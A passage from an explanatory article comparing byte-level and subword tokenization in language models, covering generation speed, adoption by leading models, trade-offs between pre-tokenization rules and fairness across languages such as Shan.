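With reasoning on, the byte version's lead on CUTE shrank to 91.2% against 89.4% for the original. The byte version also needed a filter to stop it from writing invalid characters, and it produced about a quarter as many Chinese characters per second as the original.

### Speed and adoption

Even models that group bytes into patches usually generate one byte at a time. In *Fast Byte Latent Transformer*, Kallini, Pagnoni and colleagues (2026) describe this as the main obstacle to using these models. They trained a version of BLT to generate several bytes at once, which cut the estimated amount of data moved in and out of memory by more than half. Another version, which drafts several bytes and then checks them with the full model, cut it by up to 77% without lowering task performance. Both reductions are relative to the original BLT, so they don't show that byte models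 are now as fast as subword models.

*The Efficiency Gap in Byte Modeling* (2026) found that the extra compute byte models need matters less in larger models that write from left to right, but remains substantial in diffusion models.

Minixhofer and colleagues wrote in December 2025 that all leading language models still used subword tokens. In April 2026, *Decoupling the Benefits of Subword Tokenization for Language Model Training* said the best models relied on them "almost exclusively". Recent open models such as Qwen3.8 and Gemma 4 also use them. No leading model is known to have switched to bytes, although outsiders can't always check this for closed models.

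### Compression, consistency, fairness and cost

Choosing a better subword tokenizer also involves compromises. Meister compared BPE tokenizers that were trained on the same balanced data but used different pre-tokenization rules. In the last two columns, a value of 1 means a perfect match.

| Pre-tokenization rule | Tokens per word | Inequality between languages | Match with program syntax | Match with digit groups |
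|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate punctuation | 4.78 | 0.196 | 1.000 | 0.662 |
| Claude-style | 4.33 | 0.125 | 0.748 | 0.643 |
| Digits grouped from the right | 4.34 | 0.128 | 0.545 | 1.000 |
| Whitespace | 4.39 | 0.138 | 0.409 | 0.630 |

Separating punctuation suits program code but produces more tokens and greater inequality between languages. Grouping digits from the right barely reduces compression, but the tokenizer that did this matched program syntax less well than the Claude-style one.

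No tokenizer is clearly the most accurate either. In *No Single Tokenizer Feature Reliably Predicts Downstream Language Model Performance*, the model with a WordPiece tokenizer scored highest of 15 models on a grammar test (83.7%) and lowest on a set of difficult reasoning tasks (9.9%). Rankings from small models also don't always hold for larger ones. Meister found that about one in eight pairs of tokenizers changed order when the models grew from 596 million to 1.27 billion parameters.

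More consistent splits can require more tokens. Reading single bytes is the extreme case, because a word in the same spelling always has the same sequence, but every text becomes longer. Languages also remain unequal. Shan needs 3.94 times as many bytes as English for the same content, according to Arnett and colleagues. With GPT-4o's tokenizer, it needs 8.1 times as many tokens. Switching to bytes would therefore roughly halve the gap with English, but it would also double the number of steps for Shan. An English token covers about four bytes, so content that takes one token in English would take roughly 16 bytes in Shan, compared with about 8 tokens now.

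Arnett and colleagues describe two proposals for making byte models fairer. MYTE gives short codes to meaningful parts of words, but it needs a dictionary of those parts. MAGNET learns where to divide bytes into groups separately for each script. BLT could recreate some of the inequality because it starts more patches where text is hard to predict, and text is probably harder to predict in languages with little training data.
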